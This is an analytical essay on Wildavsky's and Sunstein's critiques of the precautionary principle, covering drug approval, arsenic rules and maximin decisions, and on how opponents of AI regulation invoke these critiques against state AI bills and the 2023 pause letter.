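# Wildavsky's and Sunstein's critiques of the precautionary principle and their use in AI debates

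## The precautionary principle and Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with a possible danger before anyone has proved it is real. Governments have applied it mostly to pollution, chemicals, food and public health, and people now debate whether it should also govern artificial intelligence. Two older American critiques of the principle are part of that debate. Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993), a political scientist at Berkeley, held that a society makes itself less safe when it forbids risky trials. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, held that the principle in its strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing.

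The precautionary principle originated in West Germany, which built its environmental policy in the mid-1970s on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. By the time of Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The European Community had made it a basis of environmental policy by treaty, and the European Commission had adopted guidelines for applying it in February 2000. The United States was less receptive. Congress wrote an "adequate margin of safety" into the Clean Air Act without naming the principle, and John Graham, who ran regulatory review at the White House, said in 2002 that his government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, like a unicorn.

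Much of the dispute over the precautionary principle depends on which version people mean. The weak version is that lack of proof of harm is not a reason to refuse protective measures. Its standard example is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does not settle which measures to take, and the word "cost-effective" allows states to consider what a measure costs.

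The strong form is the rule that an activity which might cause serious harm should face restriction until its proponents show it is safe. Its usual example is a statement from 1998, when scientists, officials, lawyers and labor and environmental activists met at Wingspread, in Racine, Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures even where nobody has established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than on the public. (The strong form is not simply a later hardening of the weak one. The United Nations World Charter for Nature had already declared in 1982 that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.)

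Two forms make a coarse division. Richard Stewart, a professor of environmental law, distinguished four versions in 2002:

- Nonpreclusion: scientific uncertainty does not by itself rule out regulating an activity that may do significant harm.
- Margin of safety: regulators set limits below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
- Best available technology: an activity with an uncertain potential for significant harm must use the best available means of reducing the risk, unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.
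- Prohibition: regulators forbid such an activity unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

The nonpreclusion version of the precautionary principle is close to the one in the Rio Declaration. A technology requirement moves the burden of proof to the proponent but still lets the activity go ahead, so people can learn from it. Wildavsky's target was prohibition, which prevents that learning by stopping the activity.

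### The letter after Three Mile Island

On April 1, 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky wrote to the editor of *American Scientist*. The accident seemed to refute his recent article in the magazine, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", because the reactor would presumably not have overheated if the operators had tried harder to remove risk. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that accidents are part of life and that trying to eliminate them makes things worse.

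Wildavsky argued that people make progress by trial and error. Scientists reject hypotheses that fail, and voters throw out governments that fail. As he saw it, opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace this practice with "trial without error", his name for the demand that nothing be tried until it is known to be harmless. But people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can do nothing new. He thought the steam engine would never have met this standard. More research cannot easily meet it either, because investigators would have to prove a negative, ruling out one hypothetical harm after another at great expense.

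Wildavsky argued that the first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and that later ones improve because people find the bugs. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors left uncorrected. Banning a technology at the start therefore means judging it by its most dangerous generation and preventing the next. Meanwhile, people keep using whatever it would have replaced. He wrote that inaction is also action, and that the fair question about nuclear power was how its safety compared with that of other energy sources likely to be available within a decade at prices people would pay. More expensive energy, he thought, harms poor people, whose health suffers along with their income.

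Wildavsky also rejected the milder suggestion that a prudent person should lean toward caution. He argued that any risk assessment already weighs the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be, so someone who then adds "let's be conservative" counts the aversion to bad outcomes twice and preserves the policy they already favored. This argument works only against an analyst who has good probabilities and has weighed the outcomes properly. When the probabilities are guesses, adding a margin for error is not double counting, and Wildavsky conceded in the same passage that people make such assessments badly.

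The letter uses the two terms on which he later built his 1988 book, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing predicted dangers before they cause damage, and resilience means the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, the book's fourth chapter, illustrates both with examples from medicine. A government that forbids the sale of certain drugs is anticipating, while a biomedical industry able to invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

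In 1979 Wildavsky argued for a balance between anticipation and resilience. He wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and that it made sense to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He objected to guarding against every possible evil, because the list is endless and the cost of preparing for each one drives out small producers and concentrates activity in large organizations, which respond late and uniformly. Money spent on prevention is also unavailable when something unforeseen happens. So a society that relies heavily on anticipation may have fewer accidents but a greater chance that each one is catastrophic. For energy, this meant keeping many sources in use. Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever seemed likely to dominate the industry, a more precautionary position than his reputation suggests.

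### Searching for Safety

*Searching for Safety* (1988) develops the letter's argument into a general theory. Wildavsky now names an opponent, David Pearce, who proposed keeping technologies off the market until someone had solved the problems they create. In the letter, Wildavsky had argued that trial without error makes strictly new action impossible. He now adds that it makes every departure from past practice more expensive, so there are fewer departures, and hazards that a new method would have reduced continue to do harm.

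Judging by the table of contents, his target in *Searching for Safety* was this criterion and not the precautionary principle by name. None of the ten chapter titles mentions the principle, and the first is "Trial and Error Versus Trial Without Error". The explicit attack appears in *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia entry under the names of Aaron and Adam Wildavsky. *Risk and Safety* calls the principle "a marvelous piece of rhetoric" that assumes a regulation does no harm to health itself. Its example is a San Francisco ordinance of 2003, so Aaron Wildavsky, who had died ten years earlier, cannot have written that part. The ordinance, as quoted in the entry, follows the Rio pattern: uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protection. That wording does not require the city to ignore any harm its own measures do to health, so the objection fits the strong form of the principle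 much better.

The book opens by contrasting two views of safety. In the first, people know which path is safer and only have to choose it. In the second, safety is largely unknown and society has to search for it, often learning only afterwards whether an act led to safety or danger. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), an American Enterprise Institute post that applies the argument to AI, quotes the passage and the three propositions Wildavsky built on it.

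Wildavsky's principle of uncertainty holds that people can reduce some uncertainties, but never all of them. His axiom of connectedness adds that the same acts and objects carry both safety and harm, so nobody can remove an old risk without taking on a new one. His example is jogging. As John Semmens explained in a 1989 *Book Review* for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, a person is more likely to die during an hour of strenuous exercise than during an hour of rest, yet regular exercise tends to lengthen life. A rule against anything that raises the danger of the next hour would forbid jogging and leave people less healthy. Wildavsky therefore judged choices by their net benefit, not by the absence of harm. Walter Olson gave similar examples from regulation in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, his review for the magazine *Reason*: when the sweetener cyclamate is banned,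 people eat more saccharin, and when nuclear plants are blocked, they burn more coal and wood.

Wildavsky's case relies mainly on the rule of sacrifice, which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on instability and risk-taking among its parts. If the parts never face risks, he argued, the whole cannot adapt to new dangers. In competitive markets, for example, individual firms fail and the economy adapts. Another example, which the essay *Carrying the Fire* retells from the book, is the ecologist C. S. Holling's finding that populations in harsh, fluctuating climates absorbed extremes better than populations in stable ones. Wildavsky denied that the rule requires particular people to give up life or limb for the collective. The ecological analogy is hard to reconcile with that denial, because a wild population that recovers from a bad winter has usually lost many of its members.

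Wildavsky insisted that he was concerned with total benefits and harms and had little to offer on their distribution. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review essay, James Short (1990) replied that people who may suffer from others' errors will take little comfort from diffuse gains to society, and that fairness is a large part of what makes a risk acceptable. Wildavsky had raised the question of who bears which risks in the 1979 letter, but he answered it there on behalf of poor energy consumers, not people living near the plant.

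One remedy is to compensate the losers, but Wildavsky distrusted tort law, the American system for compensating injuries. He thought it had once been a resilient device that fitted the remedy to the harm after the fact, but had turned into disguised regulation as courts replaced negligence with strict liability. Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal* in 1988, found this distrust surprising in an otherwise admirable book. People are least willing to accept technologies that concentrate losses on a few victims, and compensation spreads the losses from a new technology's accidents. Katzman suggested that the tort system, however arbitrary its awards, may make risk-taking easier to accept.

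### The evidence from wealth and health

Wildavsky needed evidence as well as logic, since the harm from trial and error could in principle outweigh what people learn from it. His main evidence was that rich, technologically active societies are also healthy. He compared a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands. On this account, wealth gives a society resilience that it can draw on against dangers nobody foresaw. His admirers' favorite figure comes from the lawyer Peter Huber, who estimated that a 15 percent rise in income improves the safety of a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

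Wildavsky inferred from the long-run trend that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, since society keeps getting safer even as people introduce new hazards. Short thought this went too far. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through closer monitoring, and health improved in large part because of such discoveries. Governments paid for much of that monitoring, acting in advance of harm more actively than Wildavsky's preferences would seem to allow. If Short is right, the trend is partly due to successful anticipation, and Wildavsky cannot credit all of it to trial and error. His point about learning from errors still holds, but somebody has to look for them, and Short also noted that companies are unreliable at this because they have short-term reasons not to look.

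Katzman accepted that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that the relation holds for small changes in income. American infant mortality exceeded that of most industrialized countries, and people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. This matters for policy because a regulation takes a little income from people who are already well off, a much smaller change than the difference in wealth between Los Angeles and Managua.

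### When anticipation is the better strategy

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is sometimes the better strategy, depending on both how well people can predict a change and how much they know about what to do when it comes.

| | Little knowledge of what to do | Much knowledge of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Change is hard to predict | Resilience | More resilience, less anticipation |
| Change is easy to predict | More resilience, less anticipation | Anticipation |

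Anticipation is the better strategy only when regulators can both predict a danger well and know a good deal about how to remedy it. When they have only one of these advantages, preventive action can easily do more harm than good. A regulator who sees a danger coming but does not know the remedy may make it worse, and one who knows the remedy but not when or where to apply it will spend heavily in the wrong places. In the chapter on the two strategies, Wildavsky lists the knowledge that anticipation requires (what, when, how, and how much) and adds that people must then act as indicated.

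An example of the favorable case is a 1981 fire in Binghamton, New York, which Short describes, drawing on a study by the sociologist Lee Clarke. An electrical fault started the fire in a state office building, and toxic soot from a transformer's coolant spread through the building and into the streets. The soot would have stayed in the mechanical room if New York State had not exempted itself from its own fire code, which required sealed ventilation shafts near such rooms. The danger was predictable and the remedy known, so by Wildavsky's own scheme this was a case for anticipation, but the last condition on his list was not met.

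Short's other technical objection concerns Wildavsky's reliance on redundancy for resilience. Wildavsky argued that backups take over when parts fail, and that many small competitors divide the risk among them. He added that this works only if a part and its backup fail independently, a caveat Short called critical. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that in complex systems with tightly coupled parts, failures interact in ways that designers do not foresee, so that serious accidents become "normal". An engineer can calculate how often each component of such a system fails without knowing how often the whole system fails, so trials of the parts provide less information than Wildavsky's argument requires.

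In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), an essay for *The Public Interest*, Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner granted that where the slightest error could grow into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But they worried that, unlike the evils that do appear, the nightmares that might appear are unlimited. In his 1988 book, Wildavsky again agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But he was wary of the claim that the smallest probability of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, because someone can make it about almost any new chemical, and then the tiniest conceivable error is enough to halt all change. He argued that people cannot tell in advance which of the many hypothesized dangers will turn out to be real.

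This is a good reply to a person who offers only a conceivable catastrophe. It is weaker when there are specific grounds for expecting the catastrophe but little knowledge of when it would come or how to stop it. The table leaves out how severe a harm would be and whether it could be undone, so it assigns that case to resilience, just as it would a minor and reversible surprise. Katzman, summarizing what he took to be sound practice, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and a general capacity for emergency response for unfamiliar ones. Neither man explained how a society learns from an error that destroys its capacity to respond. The 1979 letter's advice to guard against the most dangerous evils and leave the rest to resilience is the beginning of an answer, but following it requires anticipation, because society would have to rank dangers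 by severity before they happen.

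## Sunstein's argument that the principle forbids every option

Wildavsky thought that precaution makes people less safe, while Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle, if regulators followed it consistently, would forbid every option they have. He made the argument in his 2003 article and extended it in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In both, he defines the strong form as requiring governments to regulate whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment has at least a little scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

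Set out in steps, the paralysis argument runs as follows:

1. The strong form restricts any option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm until someone shows that the option is safe.
2. Regulating and doing nothing are also options, so the rule applies to them just as it applies to a new product.
3. In the cases people argue about, every option carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
4. The evidence is uncertain on every side, so nobody can show that any of the options is safe.
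5. Therefore the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, and gives a regulator no help in choosing.

Most of Sunstein's examples support the third premise, that every option is risky. Regulation can withhold benefits. For example, a government that requires long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, a problem known as drug lag. As Wildavsky had also argued, regulation can push people toward dangerous substitutes such as coal, and it costs money that would have helped keep them healthy.

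His arsenic case combines several of these effects. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst estimate, the old limit was killing more than a hundred people a year, which is enough for the strong form to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the cost of removing arsenic had already closed some local water companies, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. By one estimate, regulation also causes one death for every $7.25 million spent. At that rate, spending $200 million a year would cause about 28 deaths a year, so the stricter limit might save a hundred people or, on balance, kill more than twenty. The strong form therefore forbids both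 keeping the old limit and adopting the new one.

The estimate of lives lost per dollar is the weakest part of this argument. Sunstein did not endorse any figure, and he cited economists who thought such deaths possible but unlikely. Katzman's doubt about whether small changes in income affect health also applies. Sunstein replied that he needed only a reasonable belief in the link, because the strong form of the principle, as he defined it, requires action on speculative evidence. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend heavily on his definition, since some of the risks of regulating would no longer count if the principle required better evidence.

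### No direction, or a bad one

Sunstein exempts the weak form, which he calls unobjectionable. He considers it a truism, but a useful one, because companies do demand proof of harm before they accept regulation. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. Sunstein also approves of most of the European Commission's guidelines, which ask for proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits. He approves of "prudent avoidance" too, the policy of taking low-cost precautions against uncertain dangers.

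Sunstein also distinguishes his paralysis argument from the more common charge that precaution leads in bad directions. That charge is closer to Wildavsky's, and it needs evidence about results, such as evidence that delays in drug approval kill more patients than unsafe drugs would. The paralysis argument needs only a plausible risk on each side. The two are hard to combine, because a rule that forbids every option, including regulation, cannot also lead a society to regulate too much. When other critics warned that the principle would impoverish everyone, Sunstein asked why it would not also require precautions against poverty.

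Yet in *A Concluding Note*, the last chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein writes that the people most determined to avoid danger often increase it by their efforts. This claim that precaution steers people toward harmful choices is consistent with the paralysis argument only if people apply the principle to some risks and ignore others, as he thinks they do.

Sunstein considered Wildavsky's alternative, resilience, no better than precaution as a general principle, because some ecosystems and societies recover from shocks but many do not. He described resilience as a rule of thumb that favors inaction and often works, but can lead to deadly errors.

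### Why the principle still seems to guide

Governments that invoke the principle still reach decisions, and their decisions differ. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), the second chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that the principle gives guidance only to people who wear "blinders" and attend to only some of the risks. He attributes the blinders to five psychological mechanisms, and the 2003 article gives most of the evidence for them.

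Loss aversion means that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In classic experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. A new technology's harms look like losses from the status quo, while the benefits a ban would prevent are gains nobody has yet received. A belief that nature is benevolent adds to this effect by making human inventions seem especially suspect. Most toxicologists reject the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than synthetic ones. One study attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to radiation, only 25 of them to radiation from human sources.

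The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. The danger of arsenic is obvious because it is a famous poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that strict rules for nuclear plants might lead people to use a less safe source of power.

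Probability neglect means hardly considering the odds. In one experiment, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 at 1 percent to $10 at 99 percent.

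System neglect, the mechanism Sunstein considers the largest, is the failure to see that changing one part of a system changes the others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. Some added cattle, for instance, without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. The people who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or considered the full set of effects at once. Parents in New York City showed the same neglect when they demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, then changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

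These studies are good evidence that the biases exist, but weaker evidence that the biases explain support for the precautionary principle, because the experiments did not test that. Some supporters may have noticed the risks on both sides and judged one of them to be worse.

### Clarke and Sachs

In *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* (2010), Steve Clarke pointed out that if, as Sunstein claims, bias keeps people from noticing that the principle forbids everything, it also keeps the principle from paralyzing them. The same biases would distort cost-benefit analysis, the method Sunstein prefers. Clarke does not dispute Sunstein's premises or his conclusion that consistent use of the principle would be paralyzing. He denies that this conclusion shows that real, biased people should use cost-benefit analysis instead. To establish that, Sunstein would have to show that the principle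 leads such people to worse decisions.

Clarke thought that a slower argument, using evidence on whether people can reduce their biases, was promising. Sunstein's article contains a little of that evidence. In the late 1990s, 59 percent of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming, but 52 percent said they would not support it if it cost the average household $50 a month. Showing people a cost does seem to make them consider it, and a formal analysis is one way to show it. But this kind of argument is about results, so it has to meet the same burden of evidence as Wildavsky's.

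Noah Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, denies the first premise, that any plausible risk is enough to trigger the strong form. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), he proposed a higher threshold. Regulation should be the default when an activity poses a serious threat, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat, and the activity's proponent should have to overcome that default. The proponent would not have to prove that there is no risk. Legislators would decide what it must show, which could be that the risk is acceptable or even that the benefits exceed the costs. Until the proponent meets that standard, the default could be a warning or a limit on use instead of a ban.

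Sachs accused Sunstein of building his definition from some of the most radical statements of the principle. He also noted Sunstein's remark in *Laws of Fear* that the strongest versions might reflect "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

On this account, the second premise, which applies the rule to the regulator's own choices, is also doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that people have read the principle as a decision rule, a principle about evidence, and a procedure. Sunstein treats it as a decision rule covering every option, while Sachs treats it mainly as a guide for legislators on who has to prove what. He puts the burden on the company that creates the risk.

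Sachs's best example is drug approval. A manufacturer in the United States may not sell a new drug until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration, and the country has kept this rule for decades while building a very innovative drug industry. This is strong evidence that shifting the burden of proof can give direction. But Sunstein also uses drug approval as an example of a precaution that withholds benefits. The agency's record shows that such a rule can produce decisions, and judging whether they are good requires counting both the patients harmed by approved drugs and those harmed by waiting for approval. A critic of Sachs's version therefore has to give up the paralysis argument and argue that precaution leads to bad decisions.

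Sunstein and Sachs draw opposite lessons from the same lawsuit over asbestos. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a federal appeals court ruled on the ban in 1991. Sunstein cites the ruling because it found that many substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. Sachs cites it because the court required the agency to analyze the costs and benefits of its ban and of a series of milder alternatives. The agency could not do this, and asbestos stayed on the market. Sachs calls this paralysis by analysis. The comparison with Sunstein's argument is partly fair, since a duty to weigh everything can block action when data are missing, but in this case it preserved the status quo and did not prohibit every option.

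Sunstein had anticipated a defense like Sachs's. He allowed that one could amend the principle to avoid paralysis, but thought it would then be less distinctive and more like an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Sachs's version does leave much of the weighing to legislators. It still differs from ordinary practice in how it assigns the burden of proof, which matters because the side with that burden loses when nobody has good evidence.

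### Gardiner and the case for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower principle in 2006 for Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk in 1921. One rule for such situations is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

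Sunstein (2024) retells Gardiner's example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you knew that the chance of being shot was tiny, A might be better. If you know nothing about the chances, the maximin rule favors B, and most people would agree with that choice.

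Gardiner took from John Rawls, the political philosopher, three conditions under which this is reasonable:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

He added that the threats must be realistic. His principle applies only to unacceptable outcomes, not to every plausible harm, so it replaces the first premise of the paralysis argument. Where his conditions hold, the third premise is also false, because the cautious option carries no comparable danger.

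It is hard to find cases where these conditions hold. Gardiner suggested climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein answered that people care a lot about what strict climate policy would cost them, since higher energy prices can mean unemployment and poverty. He also thought the example of modified crops now looked badly out of date, which is a warning to anyone who applies maximin to a new technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denied that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argued that a handful of practices from navigation do so better.

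### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

In 2003 Sunstein offered no replacement for the precautionary principle, and he had doubts about maximin. He worried that maximin would draw money from better understood dangers to the least understood ones. He also noted that uncertainty often becomes measurable risk as people learn more, so gathering information can be wiser than reacting to the worst case.

Two years later he gave maximin a limited role. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), the fifth chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His example was global warming. He also allowed for precautions against irreversible harms and for margins of safety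 against some lesser risks.

The Anti-Catastrophe Principle avoids the paralysis argument because it counts only catastrophes and compares how bad they are. The ordinary costs of regulation do not trigger it. It would fail to guide a choice only if the worst outcomes of two options were equally catastrophic.

Sunstein attached conditions, however. As Sachs quotes the book, the principle applies when the costs of reducing the danger "are not huge" and the spending does not take resources from more pressing problems. Sachs objected that the principle would then rarely apply, because reducing a catastrophic risk is almost always expensive. Read literally, the conditions do limit the principle to inexpensive precautions, so it would hardly cover Sunstein's own example of global warming.

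### The 2024 essay and artificial intelligence

Sunstein returned to the problem in his 2024 essay, which he described as partly a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. He argued that Knightian uncertainty is real. Economists such as Milton Friedman had argued that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein replied that his two Labradors' choices also reveal such probabilities, but that this does not make the true odds known. He asked how anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within fifty years. He conceded that complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often at least give a range for a probability, such as 1 to 5 percent.

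Sometimes a regulator can decide without probabilities. If a technology will cost society $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban makes no sense, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails when the possible outcomes include both a large net gain and a large net loss, which is when maximin becomes tempting.

In Sunstein's main example of how maximin can go wrong, allowing a new technology instead of banning it would bring a net gain of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst, and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The worst result of a ban is zero and the worst result of permission is a $10 million loss, so maximin favors the ban. But by banning the technology, society would give up a possible $2 billion to avoid a loss 1/200 as large. With only these two outcomes, permission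 would be better on average if the good one had more than about a one in 200 chance. Sunstein thinks a regulator who can bear the loss may reject maximin here, and may even follow the opposite rule and choose the option with the best possible outcome.

He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by eliminating it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and society does not lose too much by being cautious. Otherwise it can be ruinous. A society that spent whatever it took to remove one catastrophic danger of unknown probability might have nothing left for other serious dangers, even those with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

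Artificial intelligence only partly meets these conditions. Some people believe its worst case includes human extinction, which would be far worse than the worst case under most restrictions. But Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. AI is therefore a hard case by his criteria, and he says that decision theory cannot settle such cases and that they require judgment.

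Sunstein himself favors precaution at the end of the essay. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI as one example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is compatible with his warning about lost gains, because a measure can be strong without eliminating every worst case. But he gives no test for when waiting is imprudent.

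## How opponents of AI restrictions use the two critiques

Opponents of AI restrictions have taken much more from Wildavsky than from Sunstein, often through Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank. Thierer has written that Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* inspired his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The title is his term for a policy default under which people may try new technology without prior approval. His usual example is the internet. According to a summary by the venture capital firm a16z, he argues that Americans built valuable companies online without waiting for clearance, while other regions regulated first and saw much less innovation.

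### Thierer's default for AI

Thierer applied the idea to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He describes two starting points for the law, a red light and a green light. Under the red light, which he identifies with the precautionary principle, the law treats a product as harmful until its maker proves otherwise. Under the green light, people may experiment, and the law deals with most harms as they appear.

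Thierer's case for the green light applies Wildavsky's argument about learning to software. Designers revise algorithms constantly, and most failures are mundane and hard to foresee, so designers find the faults by running the systems and fixing what breaks. Rules written in advance may restrict products because of harms that never develop, and may miss harms that nobody anticipated. Unnecessary restrictions are easy to overlook because the products they prevent are never made. Rules also tend to remain in force without being updated. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 percent of its federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Some of those rules presumably needed no update, so the survey is better evidence that rules last than that they become outdated.

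Thierer would handle most problems through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. On this point he is closer to Katzman than to Wildavsky, who distrusted tort law.

Thierer makes an exception for catastrophe. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb. He thought autonomous weapons already met this test and that some police profiling software might. In these cases, he wrote, the precautionary principle is the right default. Because he joins the list with "or", it seems to include catastrophic harms that are not highly probable. But he also says that critics must prove their case with a risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits. They cannot do that when nobody knows the probabilities, and Sunstein designed his Anti-Catastrophe Principle for that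 situation.

### Two state bills and a proposed pause

A 2024 bill in the Hawaii legislature called on the state to "adhere to the precautionary principle", put the burden of proof on innovators, and regulate any substantial possible risk, even where the evidence is speculative. A new office would have decided when companies could offer new AI tools to the public. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* responded with Wildavsky's passage on trial without error and added that AI could reduce existing harms by speeding up work on medicines, self-driving cars and safer materials.

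Sunstein defined the strong form of the principle in order to refute it, and the bill's wording is very close to his definition. Sachs had accused Sunstein of attacking an unusually radical version of the principle, but legislators were now proposing something like it as law. Wildavsky's objection therefore applies to the bill, although Reason exaggerated what the bill required when it described the principle as demanding proof that a product will never harm anyone anywhere.

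The same article condemned California's Senate Bill 1047, which was a different kind of proposal. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version that passed would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harms, but not to get government approval or prove their models harmless. Thierer signed coalition letters against the bill in June and August of that year.

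After the veto, AEI published the post that applies Wildavsky's three propositions to AI. Its main criticism is that SB 1047 was written as if a government committee could choose the proper safety measures, when society has to search for them. That is a fair summary of Wildavsky but a weaker criticism of the final bill, which left much of the choice to developers. The post also infers from the rule of sacrifice that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify, should be central to safety. This use of the rule is doubtful because Wildavsky meant parts that can fail without bringing down the whole, and a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open model cannot recall the copies.

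AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes a more technical objection, directed at the European Union's AI Act. The act sorts applications by anticipated risk and requires rigorous testing and approval for high-risk ones. AEI argues that regulators designed this approach for older "big data" systems and that it suits models such as ChatGPT poorly. It proposes regulating specific applications case by case instead. This proposal is consistent with Wildavsky's view that regulators should anticipate only what they can predict, and it leaves room for strict rules where a use is well understood.

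Opponents had already used the argument about foresight against a pause. In March 2023, Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* called this a demand for nearly perfect foresight and listed failed predictions of doom, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were three to one against humanity surviving to the end of the century. It contrasted the pause with OpenAI's stated practice of releasing weaker systems first and learning from them.

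The condition in the letter resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle. The list of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Some of the warnings may also have led people to reduce the danger. OpenAI's practice is a better argument, provided that people can learn about the faults of stronger systems from those of weaker ones.

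### Andreessen and the nuclear example

Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z, made the case without the qualifications Thierer attaches to it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He names the precautionary principle as an enemy and writes that it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire. He says slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He also claims that the principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

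The claim about the precautionary principle's origin is wrong. The principle came out of West German environmental policy in general, and West Germany kept opening nuclear plants until the end of the 1980s. But the claim that avoiding nuclear power causes deaths deserves a serious answer, and Wildavsky had made a version of it after Three Mile Island.

Some of the best evidence comes from Japan, which shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and by much less in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much the price increases reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They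 estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. They compared this with a cited estimate of 1,232 deaths from the accident, which were caused by the evacuation, not radiation.

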